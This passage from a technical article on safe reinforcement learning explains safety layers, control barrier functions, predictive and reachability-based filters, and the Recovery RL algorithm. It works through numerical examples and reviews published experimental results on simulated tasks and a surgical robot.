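| Random disturbances | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |
| Unsafe starts | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |

With disturbances, the three versions earned similar rewards. With unsafe starts, the version with slack earned less (−136, against −84 with strict constraints and −94 without a layer). Sheebaelhamd and colleagues nevertheless say the layer doesn't harm performance in either case. Nearly 4,000 collisions remained in each test. Slack ensures that the agent always gets the least bad action by the model's estimate, but it can't make a state safe when a collision is already unavoidable.

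The designer must also decide beforehand which constraints may be violated. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) recommends slack only for constraints that are low priority or that the spacecraft is allowed to violate. It penalises the square of the slack, which is tiny for small violations, so it suggests very large weights such as 10¹².

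### Changes made after the projection

Dalal and colleagues put no bounds on the action in their quadratic program, although the spaceship's thrusters accept only values from −1 to 1. If a projected action falls outside the actuators' range, a later step will clip it, and the clipped action may break the safety limit.

Suppose g = (0.2, 0.1), the proposed action is (0, 0), and the model predicts that the signal will end up 0.28 over its limit. The projection gives (−1.12, −0.56). Clipping turns this into (−1, −0.56), which lowers the signal by only 0.256. Moving the second actuator further, to −0.8, would have lowered the signal by the full 0.28.

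The remedy is to include the actuator ranges as constraints in the program. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact method for one linear safety constraint with a separate range for each action component. The method computes the usual correction, fixes any component that overshoots its range at the limit it crossed, and spreads the remaining correction over the others. Each unsuccessful pass fixes at least one more component, so an action with n components needs at most n passes, provided that the proposed action is within range. The same approach handles limits on how fast an actuator can move if the program is written in terms of the change since the previous action.

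Autenrieb and colleagues also give a test for whether any solution exists, which sets every component to whichever end of its range helps most. In the example, (−1, −1) lowers the signal by 0.3, so the actuators can correct an overshoot of 0.28 but not one of 0.35. When a general-purpose solver fails, an engineer can use this test to tell whether the actuators can't meet the demand or the solver merely didn't converge.

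Clipping before the projection is a milder error. If both components of an action must lie between −1 and 1 and their sum must not exceed 1, the allowed action nearest to a proposed action of (3, 0.5) is (1, 0). Clipping first and then projecting gives (0.75, 0.25), which is safe but further from the proposed action.

Designers sometimes accept the cruder method of clipping. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) studies power-grid inverters that each correct their own output. Including all their power limits in the optimization program would couple the inverters, so each one clips its own correction instead. The paper bounds how far the grid's behaviour can then deviate from the ideal.

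Exploration noise can also undo a projection. In the training algorithm that Sheebaelhamd and colleagues list, the layer projects each action before the agent adds random noise, so the layer never checks the action that is executed. Adding the noise before the projection avoids this and has no drawback.

### Errors in the learned model

A layer can also fail because its estimate of g is wrong, particularly for states and actions that are rare in the log. Random thrusts tend to cancel out, so a log of random episodes may contain few fast approaches to a wall, which are the cases where the layer matters most. As the task policy improves, it may also visit states that random behaviour seldom reaches. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing safe-learning methods, therefore trains the linear model alongside the policy. Dalal and colleagues saw no benefit from this, but their tasks were small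 enough for random episodes to cover them well. Training the two together also leaves the layer with a poor model at the start, when the policy is most erratic.

Another part of the error comes from curvature. *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (2024) bounds the error of a linear approximation, which earlier work usually neglected. The bound grows with the square of the time step. Subtracting it from the limit makes the check sound, as long as the designer knows how fast the state can change and how sharply the safety measure can curve.

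Lu and colleagues guard against errors in the estimated weights of the prediction model. Suppose the predicted signal is a weighted sum of the state and action variables, and the true weights lie within a distance ε of the estimates. The true signal can then exceed the prediction by at most ε times the length of the combined state-action vector. An action passes only if the prediction plus this allowance stays within the limit, so larger actions need a larger allowance. As the number of observations n grows, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and more actions become acceptable.

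Their method starts from one action that experts know to be safe if the system keeps repeating it. In a datacentre, that means running the fans and water flow at very high settings, which keeps the air cold but is expensive. The method then looks for the largest ball of actions around this one from which the agent can choose freely for a whole episode. To check a ball, it searches for a model and a sequence of actions that would break the limit, and accepts the ball if it finds none. The search is approximate, so it can miss a dangerous combination. Their simulated cooling unit had five state variables and two controls, and each episode had 20 steps of 30 seconds.

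Tightening the limit under uncertainty is also the approach of robust control barriers, as *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) explains in its work on small drones with unreliable satellite positioning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) does the opposite. It trains several safety critics, measures their disagreement σ, and allows more slack when they disagree. The correction, which is the overshoot divided by the squared length of g in the ordinary formula, becomes

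overshoot / (g·g + σ²/λₛ)

where λₛ is the penalty on slack. If σ²/λₛ equals g·g, the filter makes only half the correction. This stops a confused critic from overruling the task policy, but the filter becomes weakest where its knowledge of the danger is poorest. During exploration on a machine that can break, tightening the limit is the safer choice.

### Control barrier functions

None of these repairs gives a one-step check any foresight. A control barrier function does so by changing the quantity that the filter limits. It is a function h(s) that is zero or positive inside a chosen set of safe states and negative outside it. For a system whose state changes at the rate f(s) + G(s)a, the action must satisfy

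∇h(s)·f(s) + ∇h(s)·G(s)a ≥ −α(h(s))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. Its first term is the change without any action, which the original linear model left out, and its second is the effect of the action. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the condition lets h fall quickly far inside the set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge. The condition is linear in the action, so the filter can still find the nearest acceptable action with a quadratic program.

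Consider again a car at distance d from a wall, approaching at speed v, with an acceleration between −1 and 1. A natural choice is h = d − v²/2, the distance left over after full braking. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so h changes at the rate −v − va. If α simply multiplies h by 2, the condition becomes

a ≤ 2h/v − 1

At speed 0.5, the car may accelerate at up to 0.5 when the wall is 0.5 away. At a distance of 0.3, it must brake at 0.3 or harder. At 0.125, where h is zero, it must brake fully, which it can do. The margin now depends on speed, and the filter begins to slow the car well before full braking is needed.

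Choosing h is the hard part. If h = d, the action drops out of the condition, because acceleration doesn't directly change the distance. If h = d − v²/4, the condition at the edge requires a deceleration of 2, which the brakes can't supply. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) points out that a badly chosen barrier easily makes the program infeasible once the actuators have limits. Some recent guarantees leave out those limits. For example, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) certifies that a filter always has a solution for an object with position, speed and controllable acceleration, but with unlimited acceleration. Autenrieb and colleagues include the limits but caution that being able to meet the condition now doesn't prove that the system can meet it later.

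The designer must therefore know the dynamics f and G and a function h whose condition the actuators can meet everywhere in the set. A neural network can learn a candidate for h, but someone still has to check it.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter tests a proposed action by planning ahead. From the state the action would lead to, it searches for a sequence of later actions that respects every limit and ends in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, the terminal set could be the states in which it is stationary. If the filter finds such a sequence, it executes the proposed action and stores the sequence as a backup trajectory. Otherwise, it executes the nearest action for which such a sequence exists. If the search fails at a later step, the system follows the stored backup. With an accurate model, one successful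 plan at the start is enough to keep the system safe from then on.

Suppose the car is 0.25 from the wall at speed 0.5, the time step is 0.1, and the task policy proposes full acceleration. The car would then be 0.195 away at speed 0.6 and would need 0.18 to stop, so the filter accepts the action and stores six steps of full braking. If the policy proposes full acceleration again, the car would be 0.13 away at speed 0.7 and would need 0.245 to stop, so the filter rejects the action. Even coasting would leave too little room, and the nearest acceptable action is to brake at about 0.73.

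The terminal set requires the car to end in a safe state. Without it, a filter that planned only two steps past the proposed action would have accepted the second full acceleration, because hard braking keeps the car off the wall for those two steps. The filter would have found no solution soon afterwards.

A predictive filter needs a dynamics model that is accurate over many steps, a terminal set with its controller, and enough computing power to solve an optimization problem at every step. Oh and colleagues note that methods that learn the model as they go still generally start with a rough model, an initial safe set, and a backup controller. The guarantees of these methods usually hold with high probability, not with certainty.

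### A drifting car

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler predictive filter on a simulated car that learns to drift, or corner while its rear tyres slide. The DDPG agent chooses a curvature for the car to follow and an estimate of the road's friction, which a separate controller turns into steering and tyre forces. The filter corrects only the curvature. It plans ten steps ahead, trying to keep the car within 1.5 metres of the path and 0.2 radians of the right heading. It also tries to stay close to the agent's choice and avoid abrupt changes in curvature.

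Training ran for up to 3,000 episodes of 18 seconds, each starting at about 60 kilometres per hour. Compared with the same agent without a filter, the filtered agent's average heading error was 41.7% lower, its largest heading error 27.3% lower, and its average distance from the path 26.0% lower. The accuracy of the drift hardly changed. Rewards rose faster during training with the filter, although the full run took 19 hours and 15 minutes, compared with 16 hours and 43 minutes without it. On three new tracks, the filtered agent's typical distance from the path was between 0.26 and 0.39 metres, compared with 0.37 to 0.53 metres for a conventional planner that optimises over a predicted path. The planner needed 3.6 times as much computing time on average.

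These results are good for driving but weaker as evidence of safety. Early in training, the filter changed the curvature heavily, yet episodes still ended early because the car drifted 5 metres off the path, more than three times the limit the filter was meant to enforce. Zhou and colleagues report tracking errors but not how often the car broke its limits.

Several features of the design may explain this. The filter's program lists no terminal set or backup trajectory. To save computation, it treats the car's speed, sideways slip and rate of turning as constant over the ten steps, which is doubtful when an untrained agent is driving. It also does not correct the friction estimate, though a bad estimate can disrupt the controller. Zhou and colleagues suggest that one could drop the filter after enough training if computing time is short, but that would remove the only explicit check on the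 agent's choices when the car goes into use.

### Reachability-based filters

Instead of planning at every step, a filter can work out in advance which states are safe. Let m(s) be the current safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest wall, which is negative in the failure set. Let V(s) be the smallest margin that the system will ever have from state s onwards if it follows the best possible policy for safety. With deterministic dynamics, V satisfies

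V(s) = min( m(s), maxₐ V(s′) )

A computer can start with V = m and apply this equation repeatedly. Each round extends the horizon by one step and marks as unsafe any state from which failure within that horizon is unavoidable. When V stops changing, the states where it is at least zero form the largest safe set.

The filter leaves a proposed action unchanged if V(s′) ≥ 0 and otherwise substitutes a safe one, such as the action with the highest V(s′). Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect, or least restrictive, if it always returns a safe action and never changes one that was already safe.

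For the approaching car in continuous time, V is d − v²/2, the same function used as a barrier above. But a least-restrictive filter doesn't slow the car before it reaches the edge of the safe set. Planning identifies the same states as safe as a table of V does if the horizon is long enough for the car to stop.

The method requires the designer to know the full dynamics and a bound on disturbances before exploration begins. Neural networks that approximate V have extended it well beyond the few state dimensions that exact computation can handle. Oh and colleagues cite uses in robotic walking and manipulation, air traffic control and high-speed car racing. But an approximate V can be positive in a state where failure is already unavoidable, so the filter loses its guarantee unless someone verifies the network separately.

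## Learning a recovery zone and a recovery policy

Unlike predictive and reachability-based filters, the Recovery RL algorithm of Thananjeyan and colleagues starts without a known dynamics model or a trusted backup controller. The designer supplies a binary label for whether each state violates a constraint, and a log of behaviour that includes some violations. From these, the algorithm learns a recovery zone, where it rejects the task policy's actions, and a recovery policy that acts instead. The label can mark an event such as a block toppling over, whereas a safety layer needs a quantity, such as distance or temperature, to keep within a limit.

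### From learned resets to a safety critic

A robot practising a task usually needs someone to put everything back after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to do this. The reset policy earns reward for returning to the starting conditions, which for a walking robot means standing upright near where it began. Its critic estimates how much of that reward the policy can still earn after a given action. If the estimate for a proposed action is below a set minimum, the system rejects the action, and the reset policy takes over and ends the attempt. Earlier work by Han and others had used a reset policy only after an attempt had failed.

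In simulation, an arm that learned to push a puck this way reached the same reward as the usual method with half as many manual resets. A running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and earned substantially more reward. But Eysenbach and colleagues concede that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. Requiring a full return to the start is also stricter than necessary for safety. A robot halfway down a corridor can avoid the wall without going back to the entrance, and Thananjeyan and colleagues call full resets impractical or inefficient in such cases.

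*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) drops the reset policy and estimates risk directly. Its method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), trains a safety critic on a practice task where failures are tolerable, for example in simulation or at low speed. On the real task, it samples several actions from the task policy, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk.

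A simulated four-legged robot practised running at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. With SQRL, it fell around 5% of the time while learning, about a third as often as with the same algorithm without a safety critic. In another task, a robot hand had to rotate a cube. SQRL dropped the cube least often of the methods Srinivasan and colleagues compared, but the unconstrained algorithm learned to rotate it better.

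SQRL can choose only among actions sampled from the task policy. If that policy puts nearly all its probability on driving forward, every sample will be some version of driving forward, and even the safest may hit the wall. Recovery RL keeps the safety critic and adds a separate policy that can brake or turn even if the task policy would never do so. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) accordingly groups SQRL with filters that correct single actions, and groups *Leave no Trace* and Recovery RL with methods that hand control to another policy, possibly for many steps.

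### Collecting violations before training

Recovery RL starts from a log of transitions (s, a, s′, c), where c is 1 if the state s violates a constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The log should include many different ways of violating constraints, because the critic at first learns only from this log. It doesn't need to include any successes at the task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues wrote simple controllers designed to fail. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at a random position and drove it into the nearest obstacle. In the tasks where a gripper has to lift a red block from among other blocks, they guided the gripper towards the red block and added random noise to the controller's commands near it, so that the gripper would often knock something over.

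Violations are still a small part of each log. For the basic block task, 363 of 20,000 transitions (just under 2%) contain a violating state. The highest share is about 17% (3,466 of 20,000), in a maze that the agent sees only through a camera.

On a real machine, somebody has to cause these violations, though not necessarily in a harmful way. In an earlier version of the paper, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a person could gently tip over a glass so that the robot doesn't have to learn by knocking it off the table. For one task on a surgical robot, they collected 10,000 transitions in about three hours. Those violations were harmless because the robot was only entering an invisible forbidden zone. With real obstacles, the same procedure causes collisions, but the operator can choose their speed.

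### Training the safety critic

The discounted probability of a future violation, which the critic estimates, satisfies a Bellman equation. This expresses the value at one step through the value at the next:

Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the system executes there, and γ is a discount factor for risk, separate from the one for reward. If s is a violation, the value is 1. Otherwise, it is γ times the average value at the next step. The factor (1 − c(s)) ends the calculation at the first violation, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

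Suppose γ is 0.8 and the log contains one crash. The crashed state has a value of 1, the state one step earlier 0.8, two steps earlier 0.64, and three steps earlier about 0.51. An agent that learns from a penalty has to keep crashing to learn that the earlier states are dangerous, but the safety critic can train repeatedly on the same few hundred recorded violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the critic for 10,000 updates on recorded data before the task policy took its first action.

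Each update reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation on a batch of transitions. The right-hand side is computed with a slowly changing copy of the network, so the target shifts only gradually. The method also trains two critics and uses the higher estimate, so a mistake in one network is less likely to make a dangerous action look safe.

The action a′ comes from the task policy when its action passes the check and from the recovery policy when it doesn't, so the critic estimates the danger that remains with the filter in place. As the recovery policy improves, these estimates should fall and the task policy should be able to explore more. Srinivasan and colleagues train their critic on filtered behaviour for a related reason. With data from the reckless policies of early training, the critic would rate a cautious action as dangerous merely because reckless ones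 followed it.

### The recovery zone and the switching rule

The recovery zone is the set of state-action pairs whose estimated risk is above the risk threshold ε:

recovery zone = { (s, a) : Q(s, a) > ε }

At every step, the system checks whether the current state and the proposed action form a pair in this set:

- if Q(s, a_task) ≤ ε, it executes a_task, the action the task policy proposed;
- if Q(s, a_task) > ε, it executes a_rec, the action the recovery policy chose.

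A state can therefore be inside the zone for one action and outside it for another. Thananjeyan and colleagues mapped their trained critic's risk estimates and, at a point just above a wall, the estimated risk is higher for moving down than for moving up. A critic that rated only states would be simpler, but it could start a recovery only after the agent had reached a risky state.

The system applies the rule at every step, so control returns to the task policy as soon as it proposes an acceptable action. The system executes the recovery action however high its estimated risk is, because there is no third policy to use instead.

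### Descending the critic or planning with a model

Thananjeyan and colleagues built the recovery policy in two ways. In the model-free version, a neural network maps each state s directly to a recovery action a_rec. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower Q(s, a_rec), using the critic's gradient with respect to the action. DDPG uses the same gradient to raise Q. The network outputs a single action and gets no bonus for variety, because experimenting near an obstacle is risky.

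The model-based version learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. When the system needs a recovery action, a planner looks for the sequence of actions that minimises the total estimated risk along the predicted path:

Σ Q(ŝ_{t+i}, a_{t+i}), for i = 0 to H

where ŝ is a predicted state and H is the planning horizon, between 5 and 15 steps in the experiments. The system executes the first action of the best sequence and plans again at the next step if the task policy's proposal is still too risky. For tasks with only a few state variables, the model is an ensemble of five networks. The planner tries 400 sequences, uses the best 40 to guide where it samples next, and repeats this for five rounds, which makes about 2,000 sequences per recovery action. For camera images, a network first compresses each picture into a short vector, and the model predicts how that vector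 will change.

Planning takes more computation, but it relies less on any single output of the critic. If the critic underestimates the risk of one dangerous action, the model-free policy may learn to choose that action. The planner also counts the estimated risk of the states that follow, where the critic may be accurate. It returns the least risky sequence it has found, but unlike a predictive safety filter, it doesn't have to end its plan in a state known to be safe.

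### Running and updating all parts online

After pre-training, all the parts work and learn together:

1. The task policy proposes an action, and the switching rule decides whether the system executes that action or the recovery action.
2. The agent observes the next state, the reward and the violation label. A violation ends the episode.
3. It stores the transition in a task log, with the reward and the proposed action (even when the recovery policy acted, so that the task policy learns what its own proposals lead to).
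4. It also stores the transition in a recovery log, with the violation label and the action that the system executed.
5. It trains the task policy on the task log, and the safety critic and recovery policy on the recovery log.

The recovery log initially contains all the offline data, so the critic can keep learning from violations after the filter has made new ones rare. The critic and the model-free recovery policy train on a batch of 1,000 transitions after every step, and the dynamics model trains at the end of each episode.

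Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the task policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which gives the policy a bonus for varied actions. They expected the block tasks to be hard to explore from scratch, so for every method they compared, they first trained the task critic on 1,000 transitions of successful lifting.

### How discount and threshold set the warning time

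If a violation is certain k steps ahead, the critic's value is γᵏ. The system intervenes when γᵏ > ε, so the longest warning is the largest whole number k below

ln ε / ln γ

With a threshold of 0.3 and a discount of 0.8, this ratio is 5.4, and the filter triggers 5 steps before a violation. With a discount of 0.95, the ratio is 23.5, and the filter triggers 23 steps before. The count starts at k = 1, when the proposed action leads directly to a violation. The value is then γ, so a threshold at or above γ would disable the filter.

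The warning has to come early enough for the recovery policy to prevent a crash. Suppose the car from the earlier examples is 0.205 from the wall at speed 0.5 and acts in steps of 0.1. It can still stop in time, but if it accelerates fully for one step, it will be 0.15 away at speed 0.6, where a crash is unavoidable. Even with full braking from then on, it will hit the wall five steps after the decision to accelerate. A critic with a discount of 0.8 gives that decision a value of at least 0.33, so a threshold of 0.3 blocks it. With a discount of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, the warning time is only two steps, so the filter lets the car accelerate and intervenes too late to prevent the crash.

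Applied to the settings that Thananjeyan and colleagues chose after tuning, the formula gives warnings of between two and eight steps.

| Task | Model-free: γ, ε | Warning (steps) | Model-based: γ, ε | Warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.8, 0.3 | 5 | 0.8, 0.3 | 5 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65, 0.2 | 3 | 0.65, 0.2 | 3 |
| Maze | 0.5, 0.15 | 2 | 0.5, 0.15 | 2 |
| Object extraction | 0.75, 0.25 | 4 | 0.85, 0.35 | 6 |
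| Object extraction, moving obstacle | 0.85, 0.35 | 6 | 0.85, 0.25 | 8 |
| Image maze | 0.65, 0.1 | 5 | 0.6, 0.05 | 5 |
| Surgical robot | 0.55, 0.05 | 5 | not tested | – |

Such short warnings can be enough where momentum hardly matters. In Navigation 1 and 2, each action directly changes the agent's position, and on the surgical robot each action is a small change of position, so a recovery policy can stop the motion almost at once. A heavy or fast machine would need an earlier warning.

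The threshold ε applies to a discounted probability, so it differs from the probability of a crash that the designer will tolerate. A violation that has probability p and lies k steps ahead contributes pγᵏ, so the filter reacts to that violation alone only if p is above ε/γᵏ. Navigation 1 and the surgical robot both have a warning time of five steps, but their filters respond very differently to uncertain dangers. In Navigation 1, an action may have up to a 37.5% chance (0.3/0.8) of causing an immediate collision before that risk alone triggers a recovery. On the robot, the limit is about 9% (0.05/0.55).

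Raising the discount close to 1 gives more warning, but it also makes the critic's estimates differ less between dangerous and harmless states. For example, if an untrained system has a 2% chance of hitting something at every step, wherever it is, this background risk adds up to a value of about 0.07 at a discount of 0.8, 0.28 at 0.95 and 0.66 at 0.99. With a threshold of 0.3, a discount of 0.99 would put the whole space in the recovery zone, and the task policy would never act.

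A high discount also makes the timing of the warning more sensitive to errors in the critic, because the value changes so little from one step to the next. At a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, an error of 0.1 in either direction means that the warning for a violation that is certain to happen comes between 4 and 7 steps ahead. At 0.95, the same error puts it between 17 and 31 steps ahead. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' maps of the critic, raising the discount made the estimated risk rise more gradually towards obstacles, which gives earlier notice, but at the highest setting the high estimates spread so far that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart.

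The evidence is mixed on how carefully a designer must choose the threshold. On the object-extraction task, Recovery RL had relatively few violations over a range of thresholds with a fixed discount. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) tested SQRL's way of training the critic on a simple system with position, speed and controllable acceleration, for which the true safe states are known. The critic identified most of them, but only with a suitable threshold.

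Srinivasan and colleagues show how much the threshold can change an agent's behaviour. Their agent had to reach a goal beyond two pits of lava while random disturbances affected its movements. At a threshold of 0.05 it took the long way round, and at 0.2 it crossed the narrow bridge between the pits. They tune the discount and threshold on the practice task because testing settings on the real one would be unsafe.

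### Six simulated tasks and a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In Navigation 1, Navigation 2 and Maze, the agent knows its 2D position and must reach a goal without touching obstacles, walls or the boundary. Image Maze is a shorter maze task where the agent sees only images. In Object Extraction, a gripper must lift the red block without tilting any block by 15 degrees or more, and a harder version adds another arm that swings in and out of the workspace.

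They compared Recovery RL with an algorithm that ignores the constraints and with five earlier approaches to safety:

| Method | How it handles risk |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Ignores violations, apart from the end of the episode |
| Reward penalty | Subtracts a fixed amount from the reward at each violation |
| Lagrangian relaxation | Adds a weighted risk term to the policy's training objective and adjusts the weight during training |
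| Risk-sensitive policy optimization | Uses the same term, with a weight that falls to zero on a schedule |
| Reward-constrained policy optimization | Subtracts the weighted risk estimate from the reward |
| SQRL | Combines Lagrangian relaxation with rejection of actions above the threshold |

All the methods used SAC for the task policy. Those that needed a safety critic used the same kind, with the same offline data, so differences between them should come mainly from how they used the critic. The earlier approaches train one policy both to earn reward and to avoid risk, which can conflict, while Recovery RL trains a separate policy for each aim.

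The main measure was the ratio of successes to violations, with 1 added to each count. This ratio can swing widely when violations are rare. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. It generally had at least as many successes as the other methods, with far fewer violations. The exception was the block task with the moving arm, where another method succeeded more often but was less safe.

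Compared with earlier methods, the two kinds of recovery policy did about equally well in the four navigation tasks, including Image Maze. In both block tasks, only the model-based version clearly outperformed those methods, and the model-free version did much worse. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for errors in the critic, which would fit the difference between the two designs, but they didn't test this separately.

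The physical tests used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms that are hard to control precisely. The robot had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles, guided only by overhead camera images of 48 by 64 pixels. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL's ratio was about 3 times that of the next best method. However, it was compared only with Lagrangian relaxation and the unconstrained algorithm, and was tested only with its model-free recovery policy. Recovery RL also did better than these two methods in a second task, where an invisible forbidden zone replaced the obstacles. These results show that the method can work from images on real hardware, but three runs are too few to estimate its advantage precisely.

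The earlier version of the paper, which used three seeds per simulated task, reported an advantage of 2 to 80 times in simulation and 12 times on the robot in the task with the invisible zone. With ten seeds and a few changed settings, the top of the simulated range fell to 20, which shows how uncertain such ratios are. The two robot figures can't be compared because they come from different tasks.

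The tuning may also have favoured Recovery RL. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the discount and threshold that worked best for it, then used the same values for the other methods with a safety critic. This kept the critic's training the same for all of them, but a method that uses the critic differently might do better with other values. SQRL had the least tuning of its own, because it also took its penalty weight from Lagrangian relaxation.

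### What matters most in the training

Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm one at a time on the Object Extraction task. Performance fell sharply without pre-training on the offline data, but much less when they kept the pre-training and stopped updating the critic and recovery policy during exploration. Most of the information about danger that Recovery RL needed for this task was therefore already in the offline data. This may depend on the task, since the blocks can topple in a limited number of ways and the controller that collected the data was heading for the same red block.

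The log can be fairly small. Recovery RL still did well with 1,000 transitions instead of 20,000, and its performance fell significantly only below 1,000. If the smaller log had the same share of violating states as the full one, it contained only about 18. That number is acceptable for a robot that can withstand a few gentle failures. However, the test covered a single simulated task, and the result may not carry over to more varied dangers.

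More recent work trains the recovery policy entirely offline. Shithil and Liu (2026) argue in *SEVI* that learning to recover on a physical robot is undesirable because the trials would have to take place close to failure. Instead, people steer the robot by remote control from near-failures back to safety, and the recovery policy learns from these demonstrations. Training favours actions with a low estimated risk but keeps the policy close to what the people did.

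Shithil and Liu keep the risk threshold but also have the recovery policy take over when the critic estimates that too little evidence supports its prediction. An unfamiliar action can therefore trigger a recovery even if its estimated risk is low. This guards against risk estimates that are low only because the critic has no data on the danger. They tested the system on two simulated manipulation tasks and on a real robot arm that learned to insert a USB plug, and report 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than with recovery-based safe reinforcement learning.

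## Why a recovery policy may fail to recover, and the repairs

Recovery RL reduced violations in most tasks, but some remained. To find which part of the system caused the remaining violations, Thananjeyan and colleagues measured how often the recovery policy was already in control when one occurred.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Object extraction | 95% | 98% |
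| Object extraction, moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Image maze | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

The table leaves out Navigation 1 and 2, which had almost no violations and whose published figures contradict their caption. In most of the other tasks, the estimated risk had crossed the threshold and the recovery policy had taken over, but it couldn't prevent the violation. On the surgical robot, by contrast, every violation followed an action with an estimated risk of 0.05 or less.

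Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high shares encouraging, because a system that can't learn to recover could call a human supervisor at the same moment. But their settings give only two to eight steps of warning, so the supervisor would have to respond very quickly unless the robot could stop and wait.

### Late warnings and weak recoveries

These shares don't show whether the recovery policy could have prevented the violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues count a violation against the recovery policy even when the critic triggers recovery too late.

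The car in the earlier example can slow down by at most 1 unit of speed per unit of time. If the recovery policy takes over at speed 0.6 and a distance of 0.15 from the wall, the car needs 0.18 to stop and will crash even under perfect control. If it takes over at the same speed but a distance of 0.2, the car can still stop, but a recovery policy that brakes at only 0.8 needs 0.225 and crashes as well. An earlier warning would prevent the first crash, while the second calls for a better recovery policy.

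In a simulator, an engineer can tell the two apart by saving the state at each takeover and letting a strong planner try to escape from it. If the planner fails too, the warning probably came too late.

### Unfamiliar actions, missing examples and dead ends

A recovery policy that minimizes estimated risk will also favor actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose that near a wall the log contains only coasting, with a true risk of 0.6, and gentle braking, with a true risk of 0.3. The critic estimates both correctly. It has no data on a sharp turn, which has a true risk of 0.9, and estimates 0.1, so the recovery policy chooses the sharp turn.

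The error also spreads backwards through the Bellman equation. With a discount of 0.8, the action that led to this state gets a value of 0.08, when its real value is 0.72 if the recovery policy turns. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 will let that action through, so the same error causes a bad recovery and makes the filter intervene late.

More recorded violations don't necessarily solve this. The log for the moving-obstacle task contained 896 violating states in 20,000 transitions, compared with 363 for the basic block task, yet a larger share of its violations happened without a recovery. On the surgical robot, 649 of the 6,000 recorded transitions contained a violating state. The examples also have to be varied. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the failures in an ordinary agent's training log tended to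 resemble one another, and added random behaviour to diversify them. (This is a different team from the one behind the Unrolling Safety Layer.) Logs of deliberate failures also rarely include examples of getting away from an obstacle, because the controller steers into the nearest one.

Better data can't help the recovery policy in a dead end, a state where failure is already unavoidable. The car at 0.15 from the wall is in such a state. The system can only avoid dead ends by refusing the actions that lead to them.

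### When the critic evaluates the wrong policy

The safety critic in Recovery RL estimates the risk of a changing mixture of the task and recovery policies. Early in training, this mixture can be dangerous in states where a careful policy would be safe.

Suppose a proposed action would take a robot onto a ledge that takes ten steps to cross. The task policy is untrained and the filter misses some of its mistakes, so the mixture has a 6.7% chance of falling at each step. Without discounting, its risk of falling during the crossing is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 0.5. A competent backup policy has a 0.2% chance of falling at each step, so its risk is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 0.02. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter blocks the action if its critic evaluates the mixture and allows it if its critic evaluates the backup policy.

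Closing the ledge also makes the estimate hard to correct. The task policy gets no practice there, so it may stay clumsy and the mixture may stay dangerous. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a learner driver who has run off a few narrow roads and now avoids them. The learner could practise on those roads with an expert ready to take over, which is the role of the backup policy. In Recovery RL, the estimate is also hard to correct because the critic evaluates a mixture that changes whenever training updates either policy.

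The backup policy's critic estimates the risk if the task policy takes one action and the backup policy acts from then on. The system repeats this check at every step, so it can still refuse an unsafe action later. But a risk of 0.02 for the first action doesn't mean that the whole episode has a risk of 0.02, because the task policy may act again at every step and each accepted action can add risk. If the filter accepts ten actions with a risk of almost 0.3 each, the risks add up to almost 3, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. A useful guarantee needs thresholds small enough to add up to an acceptable total.

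Of the four repairs below, the first three come with proofs that hold under particular conditions, while SEVI offers only measured improvement.

### Learning the boundary of the dead ends

DEA-RRL (Zhang et al., 2023) keeps the two policies of Recovery RL but trains the safety critic to evaluate only the recovery policy. If the recovery policy is the safest possible, the critic can separate dead ends from safe states exactly. The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that every dead end leads to failure within H steps.

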